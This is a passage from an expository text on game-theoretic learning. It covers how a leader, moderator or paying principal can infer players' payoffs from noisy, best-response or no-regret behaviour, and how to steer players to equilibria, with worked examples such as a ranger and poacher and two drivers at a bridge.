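Against a mean-based learner, a leader can sometimes earn more than the Stackelberg value by changing its strategy over time to exploit the learner's slow reactions. But Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can find a nearly optimal sequence of actions for every game, even if the leader has recovered all the payoffs and knows the exact learning rule.

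### Why noise makes probing easier

A leader learns more from each probe if the follower is noisy, since choice frequencies also show the size of payoff gaps. If the poacher follows the logit form of quantal response with a precision of 1, they go north on 88 per cent of nights when the ranger is always in the south, and on 5 per cent when the ranger is always in the north. The log odds of going north are 2 and −3, so the ranger learns both gaps and their scale from these two patrols. Binary search would need many more probes and give only the ratio of the gaps.

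In general, a leader who knows the precision can play each of its own actions for a while and work out the follower's payoff gaps from the response frequencies. It doesn't have to find the best-response regions first, because the follower plays each of its actions some of the time. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games: The Blessing of Bounded Rationality* (2022), by Jibang Wu and colleagues, studies this advantage. According to Bergerault and colleagues, the paper shows that noisy responses are more informative than perfect ones, and that the difficulty of learning need not grow exponentially with either player's number of actions.

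This advantage shrinks as the follower becomes more precise. With a precision of 5, a poacher with *d*<sub>1</sub> = −3 would go north only once in about three million nights if the ranger always patrolled there. The ranger could learn more by patrolling the north on half of all nights. The poacher's average gain from going north would then be −0.5, and the poacher would go there on about 8 per cent of nights. The choice of probes therefore matters even when the follower is noisy.

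### Choosing the next probe

Unlimited data from one fixed strategy may not be enough to learn a player's payoffs, as an example based on the proof by Bergerault and colleagues shows. Suppose the ranger patrols the north on half of all nights (*q* = 0.5), and a visitor with a precision of 1 also goes north on half of them. The visitor may be an informer, whose average gain from going north is *q* − 0.5, or a poacher, whose average gain is 0.5 − *q*. Both are indifferent at this *q*, so no amount of data from this patrol can distinguish them.

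Suppose the ranger wants the visitor to be in the north, perhaps because there is a camera there. The best patrol is always north if the visitor is an informer and always south if the visitor is a poacher. The right choice brings the visitor north on 62 per cent of nights, and the wrong one on 38 per cent. Any patrol will fall at least 12 percentage points short of the best one for one of the two visitors. Bergerault and colleagues prove that a similar pair of followers exists for every fixed strategy, so the problem is not specific to starting at 0.5. But a few weeks of always patrolling the north would probably show the ranger which kind of visitor it is.

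Their method chooses such probes automatically. It assumes that the follower's payoffs are a weighted sum of *d* known features and that the leader knows the follower's precision η. After each response, the method finds the weights that make all the responses so far most likely. It then looks for the leader strategy μ whose response should add the most information, by maximising

$$\operatorname{tr}\!\big(G^{-1} I_\mu\big),\qquad I_\mu=\eta^{2}\,\operatorname{Cov}_{b}\big[\psi_\mu(b)\big].$$

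Here ψ<sub>μ</sub>(*b*) lists the average features of the follower's action *b* when the leader plays μ, and the covariance uses the response probabilities that the current weights predict. *I*<sub>μ</sub> is the Fisher information, which measures how well one response would distinguish between similar weights. It is close to zero if the method can already predict the response almost with certainty, or if the actions the follower is likely to take all have the same features. The matrix *G* adds up the information from earlier probes, so its inverse emphasises whatever the leader knows least about. If earlier patrols have shown how much a poacher cares about elephants but not how much they fear arrest, the method will favour patrols that make the risk differ between areas the poacher finds about equally attractive.

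Bergerault and colleagues judge the result by how much the leader loses when it picks the best strategy for the estimated weights instead of the true ones. They prove that errors in the weights affect this loss only by changing the follower's predicted responses to two strategies, the one the leader picks and the one it should have picked.

After *K* responses, the leader's loss is at most proportional to *K*<sup>−1/2</sup>, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about four times as many responses. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case. The proof uses a game in which one of the leader's *d* actions makes the follower slightly more likely to do what the leader wants, while the others have no effect. The leader has to divide its *K* rounds among all *d* actions to find the useful one. Whatever method the leader uses, its expected loss is at least √(*d*/*K*)/44 times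 its largest possible payoff for at least one choice of the useful action.

The upper limit on the loss holds only after a preliminary round of probing, whose length grows exponentially with the precision and the size of the weights because a precise poacher hardly ever makes an inferior choice. The limit also measures only the quality of the leader's final strategy, so a ranger using this method might lose a lot of elephants while experimenting. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar instead count everything the leader loses along the way.

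Bergerault and colleagues tested the method on a simulated anti-poaching game based on recorded elephant movements in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon. The park was a grid with 23 accessible cells. The ranger chose how often to use each of 23 patrol schedules, and the poacher responded by choosing a cell. A cell's value to the poacher depended on the wildlife there and fell by up to two thirds if the patrol covered it completely. The method had to estimate three weights, one each for the value of a cell, its patrol coverage and the product of the two.

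The researchers compared active probing with choosing the ranger's patrols at random, either once or every night, and with watching a ranger and a poacher who were already in equilibrium. They observed up to 1,600 poacher actions and averaged the results over 50 runs. When the ranger's aim was to minimise the poacher's payoff, active probing did about as well as the best alternative, which had the advantage of watching a ranger who already used the optimal patrol. The researchers then gave the ranger ten new aims, such as protecting particular cells, without any further observations. Active probing produced better patrols for these aims than any alternative. It had tested the poacher's responses to many patrols, and its rule for choosing probes does not depend on the ranger's aim.

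The preliminary probing made little difference in this game, so the theory's exponential bound may be too pessimistic for some practical cases. But the simulated poacher followed the logit formula exactly, with a precision that was given to the method, and considered only the three features. The poacher also responded to each patrol as if it were the only one. A real poacher might take weeks to notice that the patrols had changed, and the ranger would then face the same delays as a leader playing against a learner.

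## Probing players with recommendations

An observer outside the game can change what the players expect of one another, even with no patrols to vary. Alanqary and colleagues study an observer, called a moderator, who can only recommend actions. In each round, the moderator announces a probability distribution over combinations of actions, draws one combination from it, and privately tells each player their own action. The moderator then sees who obeys. This resembles the traffic light at the bridge, except that the moderator doesn't know the payoffs and may announce distributions whose recommendations the players want to disobey.

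A player can learn something about the other players' recommendations from their own. Suppose the distribution at the bridge gives "both yield" a probability of 0.6, and "only Row goes" and "only Column goes" 0.2 each. If the moderator tells Row to yield, Row can infer that Column was also told to yield with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Row prefers to go when this probability is above 2/3, so Row disobeys. By changing the distribution, the moderator can give Row different beliefs about Column, much as the ranger changed the poacher's situation by changing the patrol.

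### Two kinds of feedback

Under best-response feedback, a player always plays a best response to its belief, choosing at random if several tie. Under what Alanqary and colleagues call quantal-response feedback, a player may take any action at least as good as the recommended one, and better actions are more likely. Ordinary logit choice also allows worse actions. The moderator doesn't know the players' precision, so it can't use the logit formula to convert frequencies into payoff gaps. It records only which actions ever occur.

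When a player has two actions, both kinds of feedback show only which action is better at each belief. They differ when there are three actions. In the table, a player chooses between A, B and C, and *p* is the probability that the opponent plays left.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoffs of A against left and right** | 3, 0 | 4, −2 |
| **Payoffs of B** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Payoffs of C** | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
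| **Best response if *p* is below 1/3** | C | C |
| **Best response if *p* is between 1/3 and 2/3** | B | B |
| **Best response if *p* is above 2/3** | A | A |
| **Expected payoffs of A, B and C at *p* = 0.53** | 1.59, 2, 1.41 | 1.18, 2, 1.41 |
| **Possible responses at *p* = 0.53 if the moderator recommends A** | A or B | A, B or C |

Best responses are the same in both games at every belief, so a moderator with best-response feedback can never tell the games apart. With quantal-response feedback, the moderator can recommend A at *p* = 0.53 and wait to see whether the player ever takes C. This works for any *p* between 1/2, where A and C tie in game 1, and 5/9, where they tie in game 2.

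The difference matters if, for example, B becomes unavailable. A player with *p* = 0.53 would then choose A in game 1 and C in game 2, and an observer who had seen only best responses could not predict which action the player would choose.

### What each kind of feedback identifies

By recommending each action in turn while keeping the player's belief the same, the moderator can learn the player's whole ranking of actions at that belief from quantal-response feedback, but only the top of the ranking from best-response feedback.

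Alanqary and colleagues prove that the full rankings identify the payoffs up to shifts and positive rescaling in generic games without weakly dominated actions. An action is weakly dominated if some other action does at least as well whatever the opponents do. They first take two actions and list the payoff gap between them for each combination of the opponents' actions. The rankings give the sign of the average gap at every belief. If some gaps are positive and others negative, the beliefs at which the sign changes determine the ratios between the gaps.

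This gives a separate unknown scale for each pair of actions. The proof then links the scales using the fact that A's advantage over C equals A's advantage over B plus B's advantage over C. In both example games, A's advantage over B is a multiple of (1, −2) and B's advantage over C is a multiple of (2, −1). If A and C tie at 1/2, A's advantage over C is a multiple of (1, −1), so the two multipliers must be equal. If A and C tie at 5/9, A's advantage over C is a multiple of (4, −5), so the first multiplier must be twice the second.

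Both conditions are necessary. If A beat C whatever the opponents played, the sign would never change and the moderator could not learn by how much A was better. "Generic" rules out coincidences such as payoffs of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), where all three actions tie at the same belief. In that case, changing (1, 1) to (0.5, 1.5) would not alter the ranking at any belief.

Alanqary and colleagues also describe geometrically what best responses don't determine. Each action is a point whose coordinates are its payoffs against left and right. The belief at which A and B tie depends only on the slope of the line between them. Moving A from (3, 0) to (4, −2) doubles the line's length but keeps its slope, so the best responses don't change. With more opponent actions, the points become the corners of a many-sided solid. Best responses determine which way the relevant faces point, but the faces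 can shift parallel to themselves as long as every corner remains the furthest point for the same beliefs.

How much freedom this leaves depends on the game. If a poacher can hunt in three equally good areas and only wants to avoid the ranger, all three tie for best when the ranger is equally likely to be in each. The moderator can then see where each area overtakes each of the others, so best responses are enough to determine the relative scales. In the three-action example, B is better than both A and C whenever they tie, so the moderator can never observe that tie from best responses.

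### How many rounds it takes

To find the payoffs from quantal-response feedback, the moderator starts with distributions under which the opponents' actions are certain. The player's responses show the sign of each payoff gap. The moderator then chooses one combination of opponent actions for which the gap is positive and one for which it is negative, and uses binary search to adjust their relative probabilities until the player is indifferent. The probabilities at that point give the ratio of the two gaps. Finally, the moderator solves a set of linear equations to put all the pairs of actions on the same scale.

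With *n* players, at most *m* actions each and *M* combinations of actions, the number of distributions needed for a precision of ε is at most proportional to

$$n\,m\,M\,\log(1/\epsilon).$$

For three players with four actions each, there are 270 ratios to find. Ten halvings per ratio require 2,700 distributions, and finding the signs requires another 48. For ten players with four actions each, the halvings alone would require about 157 million distributions, because *M* grows exponentially with the number of players.

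Each distribution also needs many rounds, because the moderator learns that an action is acceptable only when the player takes it. Alanqary and colleagues prove that

$$m\,e^{\eta C}\,\ln(1/\delta)$$

rounds are enough to check one action with an error probability of δ, where η is the precision and *C* is the largest payoff gap. The table applies this bound to the 2,700 distributions in the three-player example, allowing a 5 per cent chance of any error.

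| Precision times largest gap, η*C* | Rounds per distribution | Total rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 120,000 |
| 1 | 120 | 320,000 |
| 5 | 6,500 | 17 million |
| 10 | 960,000 | 2.6 billion |

As the precision grows, the feedback approaches best-response feedback and the bound goes to infinity. Players with a precision of zero are the easiest to learn from, although under ordinary logit choice they would reveal nothing. They are easiest only because players are assumed never to take an action worse than the recommended one. If a player took a particular inferior action by mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, the moderator would have about a 70 per cent chance of seeing it at least once in 120 rounds. The moderator would then count the action as acceptable and continue the search in the wrong half of the interval.

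### Recommendations that players will follow

A moderator who only wants players to follow its recommendations needs to know much less. Whether a distribution is a correlated equilibrium depends only on the players' best responses, so the player in games 1 and 2 would follow recommendations drawn from the same distributions. Alanqary and colleagues give an algorithm that finds correlated equilibria with either kind of feedback.

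The algorithm tracks all the payoffs that fit the responses so far. It takes a point near the centre of this set as its guess, computes a correlated equilibrium of the guessed game, and draws recommendations from it until a player disobeys. Suppose the guess is that both drivers at the bridge would lose four times as much in a collision as they gain by going against a yielding driver. The distribution with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 is then a correlated equilibrium, because a driver would go only if at least 80 per cent sure that the other will yield. If Row goes when told to yield, the moderator learns that Row's loss is at most three times the gain, which rules out the guess.

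The moderator's regret in each round is the sum of the players' expected gains from disobeying, each weighted by the probability of the recommendation. Row's deviation contributes 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Over *T* rounds, total regret is at most proportional to *nM* log *T*, so the average per round quickly approaches zero. The proof shows that a disobedient response can cause large regret only if the remaining set of payoffs is wide in the direction the response cuts. Such cuts are rare because each one removes a substantial part of a slightly enlarged version of the set.

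The moderator can have low regret without learning the payoffs. If its first guess leads it to recommend that Row always go and Column always yield, both players obey forever and the algorithm never updates. The algorithm also doesn't try to choose the best correlated equilibrium, so the players could be stuck in one when both would do better in another that they would also obey.

### Whether players believe the recommendations

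These results assume that each player expects the others to obey. That is plausible when the moderator recommends a correlated equilibrium, but a probe usually isn't one. Suppose the moderator announces that it will always tell Row to go, and will tell Column to yield or go with equal probability. If Row expects Column to obey, yielding earns Row 4 on average and going earns 3.5, so Row yields. But Column, expecting Row to go, would earn 2 by yielding and 0 by going, so Column has no reason to obey an instruction to go. If Row realises this, Row expects Column to yield and goes. Row would do the same whatever probabilities the moderator announced, so the moderator would wrongly conclude that Row has nothing to lose from a collision.

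People in experiments do seem to distinguish between recommendations in this way. In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) had subjects play chicken with private recommendations drawn from publicly announced distributions. Subjects typically followed the recommendations only if these came from a correlated equilibrium that paid more than the available Nash equilibria. Many of the moderator's probes would not meet this condition.

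Players may not follow recommendations even when these form a correlated equilibrium. *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* reports an experiment with the closely related hawk-dove game, in which subjects were reluctant to follow certain recommendations. They did follow them when their opponents were robots that always obeyed, even if another person received the robot's earnings. Their reluctance therefore came from doubts about what the other player would do, not from concern about the other player's payoff.

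A moderator would mistake such doubts for preferences. If Row expects Column to ignore one in five instructions to yield, Row will go only when the announced probability of yielding is above 5/6, since 0.8 × 5/6 = 2/3. The moderator would infer that Row's loss from a collision is five times the gain from going, when it is only twice the gain.

Players' trust in recommendations can grow with experience. In *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games* (2022), participants saw a rating based on earlier participants' experience with the recommendations, and travel-time forecasts that allowed for some drivers ignoring the advice. In the long run, their route choices closely matched the recommendations. But these recommendations were worth following, so the result doesn't show that people would trust a series of probes. *Learning When to Take Advice* (2012) proposes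 a statistical test for players to check whether a mediator's suggestions form a correlated equilibrium. A moderator who changed the distribution every 120 rounds might never earn the trust of players who used this test.

Alanqary and colleagues also assume that players respond fully to each new distribution and ignore the future. No-regret learners may respond much more slowly. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, combine recommendations with payments to learn from such learners. A player who looks ahead might disobey to influence later recommendations. For example, Row could refuse to yield in the hope that the moderator will eventually tell Column to yield every time.

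### Disclosing facts instead

A sender can avoid the problem of disobedient opponents by changing players' beliefs about the world instead of about one another. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender sees a fact that the receiver doesn't, and commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal. *No-regret Bayesian Recommendation to Homogeneous Users* (Feng, Tang and Xu, 2022) studies a platform that knows each video's quality but not the users' preferences.

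Suppose half the videos are good, and users gain 1 from watching a good video and lose 2 from watching a bad one. The platform recommends all the good videos and a share *s* of the bad ones, so a recommended video is good with probability 1/(1 + *s*). Users watch if this probability is at least 2/3, that is, if *s* is at most 1/2. By finding this limit, the platform learns that users lose twice as much from a bad video as they gain from a good one.

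Feng and colleagues use a cautious form of binary search because the platform loses the whole view if it recommends too many bad videos, but only a little if it recommends too few. If the platform knows how users rank the types of video, its total loss over *T* rounds grows only like log log *T*, and no method can achieve slower growth.

If the users' beliefs are also unknown, their responses may not reveal their payoffs. For example, users who think two thirds of videos are good, and who lose 4 from a bad one, would have the same limit of 1/2. Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue*, point out that the boundaries between best responses depend only on the products of prior probabilities and payoff gaps. A sender can therefore choose what to reveal without knowing either one separately. The sender can separate them by counting good and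 bad videos, but only if users' beliefs match the true frequencies.

A sender also has less control over beliefs than a moderator who can announce any distribution. If only one video in 1,000 is bad, the platform can get users to judge at most two in 1,000 as probably bad. Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove that in some cases any sender's loss grows exponentially with the number of possible states of the world. In these cases, the sender has to find an action that is best at only one of exponentially many candidate beliefs, which is similar to a leader's search for a tiny best-response region. Receivers may also have their own sources of information, and *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) considers a sender who must learn what such a source reveals from its effect on the receiver's actions.

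*Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) considers a sender who knows the receiver's payoffs but not their beliefs, and can find those beliefs by binary search. A receiver who returns repeatedly may give misleading responses to get better information later. The sender therefore waits a fixed number of rounds before using each response. An impatient receiver then gains little from misleading the sender, and will do so only when they give up little immediate payoff, so the error in the estimated belief is small.

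## Paying players to reveal their payoffs

A principal with money can change what each action is worth to the players, so it doesn't have to work through their beliefs. At the bridge, the principal could measure Row's gain from going by finding the payment that made Row willing to yield. But this assumes that Row responds correctly and immediately to each offer. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang et al.) shows how a principal can learn the payoffs of players who respond late, erratically or according to rules the principal doesn't know.

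In their model, all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The principal knows this range and the players' possible actions, but nothing else about the payoffs. In every round it promises each player a nonnegative payment for each of that player's actions. It then sees what the players do and pays them. Payments add to payoffs, and regret is calculated from the totals. The principal assumes only that over *T* rounds no player's regret exceeds *C*√*T*, where *C* is a constant. Exponential weights and other standard learning rules meet this condition.

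### Why raising the offer fails

For example, a single player might have two actions, A and B, worth 0.7 and 0.2. If the player always takes the better action, the principal can raise the payment it offers for B until the player switches. The switch happens at 0.5, the gap between the payoffs.

A no-regret player can mislead this principal in either direction. Suppose the principal offers nothing for 1,000 rounds, over which A would have earned 500 more than B. The principal then offers 0.6 for B, which makes B better by 0.1 per round. A player who compares total earnings, as many learning rules roughly do, will take another 5,000 rounds to switch. A principal who gave up before then would conclude that the gap was larger than 0.6, when it is 0.5.

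The opposite error can occur if the player has been responding well. Suppose the player takes A for 1,000 rounds without payments, then takes B for 1,000 rounds while the principal offers 1 for it. The player earns 700 + 1,200 = 1,900. Either action alone would have earned 1,400, so the player's regret is −500. If the principal now lowers the offer to 0.4, A is better by 0.1 per round, but the player could keep taking B for 5,000 rounds before having any regret. The principal would conclude that the gap was smaller than 0.4. Zhang and colleagues point out that a player with a regret of −*K* for every action can do anything for about the next *K* rounds.

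### A contest over payments

The solution is for the principal to act as if it were the player's opponent in a zero-sum game. The player wants to earn as much as possible, including payments, and the principal wants to keep these earnings low. The principal can choose how much to offer for each action, as long as each offer is between 0 and 2 and the offers average 1 per action.

With two actions, the offers add up to 2. A and B are then worth 0.7 + 0.2 + 2 = 2.9 together, so the better of the two is always worth at least 1.45. The principal can hold the player to exactly 1.45 only by making the actions equally good, which requires offers of 0.75 for A and 1.25 for B. Any other division makes one action worth more than 1.45, and the player can take that one. The principal's only equilibrium strategy is therefore (0.75, 1.25), and the difference between these offers is the payoff gap of 0.5.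 In general, the equilibrium offer for action *a* is

$$p^*(a)=1+\bar u-u(a),$$

where ū is the player's average payoff over all its actions. The offers cancel every difference between the payoffs, so the principal can read the differences off them. They don't reveal ū, which has no effect on the player's choices.

The principal can't calculate these offers, because it doesn't know the payoffs. But it can approach them by trial and error. If the player has just taken A, a slightly lower offer for A would have reduced the player's earnings by the same amount whatever A is worth to the player. The principal therefore knows which way to move its offers after seeing only the player's action. It uses projected gradient descent, a standard no-regret rule:

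$$p^{t+1}=\Pi\big[p^{t}-\eta\,e_{a^t}\big].$$

Here *e*<sub>a<sup>t</sup></sub> is a vector with 1 for the action the player took and 0 for the others, η is the step size, and Π moves the result to the nearest permitted set of offers. With two actions, the offer for the action taken falls by η/2 and the other rises by η/2. Zhang and colleagues set η to √(*m*/*T*), where *m* is the number of actions, so η is about 0.014 for two actions and 10,000 rounds.

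The table shows the principal's offers to a player who starts with A and then always takes the action that would have earned more in total so far.

| Round | Offers for A and B | Worth of A and B, including offers | Lead of A over B in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.70, 1.20 | 0 |
| 36 | 0.75, 1.25 | 1.45, 1.45 | 9 |
| 73 | 0.49, 1.51 | 1.19, 1.71 | 0 |
| 110 | 0.75, 1.25 | 1.45, 1.45 | −10 |

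By round 36 the offers are right, but A is so far ahead in total that the player keeps choosing A. The offers overshoot until the player switches to B, then swing back and overshoot the other way. The offers in any one round may be badly wrong, but their average over all the rounds approaches (0.75, 1.25). The errors caused by the player's slow reactions, which ruined the simpler method, largely cancel out.

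### Why the average is accurate

The proof combines the principal's regret with the player's. Offers of 0.75 and 1.25 in every round would have limited the player to 1.45 per round. The principal's gradient descent has low regret, so the player's total over 10,000 rounds exceeds 14,500 by less than 90. If *C* is 1, the player's regret is at most 100, so playing either action in every round would have earned at most about 14,690.

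So neither action is worth more than about 1.47 at the average offers. The two actions' values always sum to 2.9, so neither is worth less than about 1.43. The average offers are therefore within 0.02 of the equilibrium offers, and the estimated gap is within 0.04 of the true one.

With more actions the guarantee is weaker, because one action could be well below the average while all the others are slightly above it. For a precision of ε, the principal needs a number of rounds proportional to

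$$\frac{m^{3}+C^{2}m^{2}}{\epsilon^{2}}.$$

The guarantee holds for every learning rule that keeps regret below the limit, and the principal doesn't need to know which rule the player uses.

Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar proved that a leader without payments can't have such a guarantee, because a learner can stick to one reply while the leader adapts to it. If a player stuck to A here, the offers would reach 0 for A and 2 for B within about 140 rounds. A would then be worth 0.7 and B 2.2, so the player's regret would grow by 1.5 per round. The principal also knows a definite limit on regret, whereas the leader in the impossibility theorem knows only that average regret eventually vanishes.

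### Several players at once

With several players, the principal has to control the others' actions while it studies one player. At the bridge, where payoffs range from 0 to 7, it can offer Column 14 for yielding, which makes yielding better for Column by at least 7, whatever Column's payoffs are and whatever Row does. While Column yields, the principal applies the single-player method to Row and finds that Row gains 1 by going. It then pays Column to go and finds that Row now loses 2 by going. Two more phases, with the drivers' roles reversed, reveal Column's payoffs.

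After thousands of rounds in which the principal paid Column to yield or to go, Column might have a large negative regret. Its actions would then reveal nothing for a long time in the phases meant to study it. Zhang and colleagues prevent this with private signals. The principal sends each player whose cooperation it is paying for a signal naming the action to take, and sends the player under study a special signal used for nothing else. They assume that each player's regret stays below *C*√*T* for each signal separately and at every point in the process, which a player could achieve by running a separate learning rule for each signal.

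If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the principal offers 2 for the named action, so a player who ignores the signal loses at least 1 each time. Because regret is limited, a player can ignore each such signal in at most *C*√*T* rounds. The player under study receives the same special signal in all its phases, so its behaviour in one phase can affect the next. The proof in the paper's first version handles this by bounding the sum of the errors after each phase, which also limits the error in any single phase.

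If *M* is the number of combinations of actions, the total number of rounds is a polynomial in *M* divided by ε². Two lower bounds show that the principal can't avoid either part of this cost:

- In each round the principal sees one of *M* combinations, which gives it at most log<sub>2</sub> *M* bits of information. Ten drivers with two actions each have 1,024 combinations and 5,120 unknown payoff gaps. Learning each gap to about one part in 1,000 takes ten bits, and a round supplies at most ten, so the principal needs at least about 5,120 rounds.
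- A player who acts as if its payoffs were slightly different, by up to ε, has an average regret of at most ε. The limit allows this if ε is at most *C*/√*T*. After 10,000 rounds with *C* = 1, no method can reliably distinguish a gap of 0.50 from one of 0.51.

Yorulmaz and Başar reduce the cost by again testing one offer at a time, but with a new signal for each test. They assume that the player starts afresh with each new signal, so negative regret from earlier tests doesn't matter. In the example with A and B, the principal knows at first only that the gap is between 0 and 1. It offers 0.25 for B for 256 rounds under one signal, and 0.75 for 256 rounds under another. With *C* = 1, the player's regret in each test is at most 16. The player loses 0.25 each time it takes B at the lower offer, so it can do so in at most 64 rounds. At the higher offer, it can take A in at most 64 rounds. The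 frequencies therefore show the principal that the first offer was too low and the second high enough. Allowing for some error, it concludes that the gap is between 0.17 and 0.83.

It then tests two new offers within this range. One of them may be so close to the true gap that the frequencies are inconclusive, but the other is then far enough away to give a clear result. The tests become longer as the range narrows, so the last few account for most of the rounds. With *n* players, the total is proportional to

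$$\frac{M n^{3} C^{2}}{\epsilon^{2}},$$

which grows only in proportion to *M*, instead of as a higher power of *M*.

### Faster learning from players who reason

The first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper also considers players who never take an action that iterated elimination of dominated actions rules out. An action is dominated if some other strategy does better whatever the other players do. Once all the players discard their dominated actions, further actions may become dominated, so the process repeats until no dominated actions remain.

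Such players react to an offer immediately. An offer of 2 makes an action dominant, so the other players take it, and the player under study knows that they will. The principal can then find each payoff gap by binary search. The number of rounds is proportional to *nM* log(1/ε), and no method can do much better. At the bridge, finding the payoffs to within a thousandth of their range takes about 80 rounds. With no-regret players and *C* = 1, the second lower bound implies that the same precision takes on the order of a million rounds. The payoffs and the principal's powers are the same in both cases, and nearly all the extra rounds come from allowing players to learn slowly.

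### How much the principal has to pay

The principal can sometimes pay less by learning more slowly. If a single player always takes its best action, the principal can offer 0 for B, then 0.01, then 0.02, and so on. It pays nothing until the player accepts at about 0.5, so learning the gap costs about 0.5. Binary search needs fewer rounds, but the principal pays at least 0.5 every time the player accepts an offer. With several actions, raising the offer gradually costs close to the sum of the gaps between the best action and each of the others, however precise the estimate.

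The principal pays a no-regret player much more. In the equilibrium of the zero-sum game, the player takes A and B equally often and receives 1 per round on average, so over 10,000 rounds the principal pays about 10,000 to estimate a gap of 0.5.

With several players, the cost is high even if they respond perfectly. Suppose the bridge has a keeper who earns 1 by keeping it closed and nothing by opening it. While it is closed, both drivers get zero whatever they do. The principal can learn about the drivers only when the bridge is open, so it has to pay the keeper at least 1 in every informative round. Zhang and colleagues use a game of this form to prove that, in the worst case, the total payment needed to learn the payoffs of *n* players is at least a constant fraction of the number of rounds needed for *n* − 1 players. This assumes that each player's payment depends only on its own action.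 The total payment is also at most proportional to *n* times the number of rounds, so minimizing it is nearly the same problem as minimizing the number of rounds.

Besides paying the players, the principal has to bring about the outcomes it wants to learn about. To measure what Row loses in a collision, the principal pays Column to go and adjusts Row's offers until Row is indifferent. Row then also goes in about half the rounds. Over the four phases at the bridge, the drivers collide in roughly a quarter of the rounds. A principal might accept this in a simulation or a game for small stakes, but not on a real road.

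### Steering players towards a chosen outcome

Zhang and colleagues want to learn the payoffs mainly to steer the players. Suppose the principal assigns a value to each outcome of the game and wants to maximize the average value minus its payments. The best it can aim for is a correlated equilibrium with payments, which is a rule for recommending actions and a set of payments that together ensure that no player gains by disobeying. An ordinary correlated equilibrium is the special case in which the principal pays nothing.

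Suppose the principal at the bridge gains 10 whenever both drivers yield and nothing otherwise. Without payments, it can recommend that both yield in half of all rounds, that only the first driver goes in a quarter, and that only the second goes in the remaining quarter. A driver told to yield then believes that the other will yield with probability 2/3, which is just low enough for the driver to obey. The principal earns 5 per round on average. If it instead always tells both to yield and pays each driver 1 for doing so, it earns 10 − 2 = 8. If mutual yielding were worth only 3 to the principal, it would earn more without payments, 1.5 instead of 1. The two schemes are equally good when mutual yielding is worth 4.

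In some games the principal does better if payments depend on the recommendations as well as the actions. It can then pay a player only when it makes a recommendation that the player would otherwise not follow. If the principal knows the payoffs, it can find the best combination of recommendations and payments efficiently with linear programming.

A principal that doesn't know the payoffs can first learn them approximately, then compute the best equilibrium with payments for the estimated game and recommend actions from it for the remaining rounds. It adds a small bonus for obedience, partly to cover errors in the estimated payoffs. If another player disobeys, those who obeyed receive a larger payment, so obeying is the best choice whatever the others do.

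The principal must balance four kinds of loss. Zhang and colleagues spend about *T*<sup>2/3</sup> rounds on each learning phase and set the part of the bonus that doesn't cover errors to *T*<sup>−1/4</sup>. The table shows how the average losses per round then shrink, omitting constants that grow with *M*.

| Source of loss | Rate | 10,000 rounds | 100 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds spent learning | *T*<sup>−1/3</sup> | 0.046 | 0.002 |
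| Errors in the estimated payoffs | *T*<sup>−1/3</sup> | 0.046 | 0.002 |
| Bonus for obedience | *T*<sup>−1/4</sup> | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Rounds in which players disobey | *T*<sup>−1/4</sup> | 0.1 | 0.01 |

A larger bonus would reduce disobedience but cost more in all the other rounds, which is why the last two losses are equal. The total loss falls like *T*<sup>−1/4</sup>, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

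In the long run, the principal can't count on earning more than the value of the best equilibrium with payments, even if it knows the payoffs from the start. The players could play a Nash equilibrium of whatever game the principal's signals and payments create in each round, and have almost no regret. The limit also applies against any players with low swap regret for each signal. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) similarly shows that a leader who makes no payments can't earn more than the Stackelberg value against a learner with low swap regret.

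### Steering when the payoffs are known

The second stage adapts *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023), which assumed that the principal knew the payoffs. Suppose the two hunters in the original stag hunt are both hunting hare, which earns them 1 each instead of the 3 each they would earn if both hunted stag. The principal promises a small bonus α to anyone who hunts stag, plus 3 if the other hunter does not. Hunting stag is now better whatever the other hunter does, and once both hunt stag, the principal pays only the bonus.

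The main part of this scheme comes from Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz. They showed that, for any Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises, a principal can promise payments that make each player's equilibrium action at least as good as the alternatives, whatever the other players do. The principal owes nothing if everyone plays the equilibrium. No-regret players also need the bonus, α, because without it they could be indifferent between the old action and the new one. If regret grows like √*T*, players take the wrong action in at most about √*T*/α rounds. Setting α to about *T*<sup>−1/4</sup> then makes both the average payment and the share of wrong actions shrink like *T*<sup>−1/4</sup>.

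Total payments still grow like *T*<sup>3/4</sup>, and Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that no fixed budget is enough for every game. Players in a bad equilibrium can take the principal's money whenever the offer is large enough to move them, then return to that equilibrium. They may have some regret each time, but a fixed budget pays for only a limited number of such rounds, so their average regret still vanishes.

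They also prove that payments alone can't always steer players to an equilibrium in which they randomise. Suppose two players each earn 1 if they choose the same action and lose 1 if they don't, and the principal wants them to randomise equally. The players can always coordinate on one action instead, and the principal can stop them only with payments that don't shrink over time. If the principal can also recommend actions, it can draw the recommendations at random and pay the players a small bonus for following them. A principal who wants to steer players to whichever equilibrium it chooses therefore needs to be able to recommend actions, even if it already knows the payoffs.

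Yorulmaz and Başar combine learning and steering instead of doing one after the other. Their principal sets aside about *T*<sup>3/4</sup> of the *T* rounds for learning, spreads them over the whole game, and improves its recommendations as its estimates become more accurate. The method also works in games where players move in turn and the principal sees only the moves they make. In these games the principal has to promise larger payments, because it can't see what players would have done at points they never reached. Its average payment falls only like *T*<sup>−1/8</sup>, so halving it can take 256 times as many rounds. In simulations of a stag hunt, the players learned to follow recommendations almost immediately, while the recommendations improved more slowly.

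### Conditions for learning by payment

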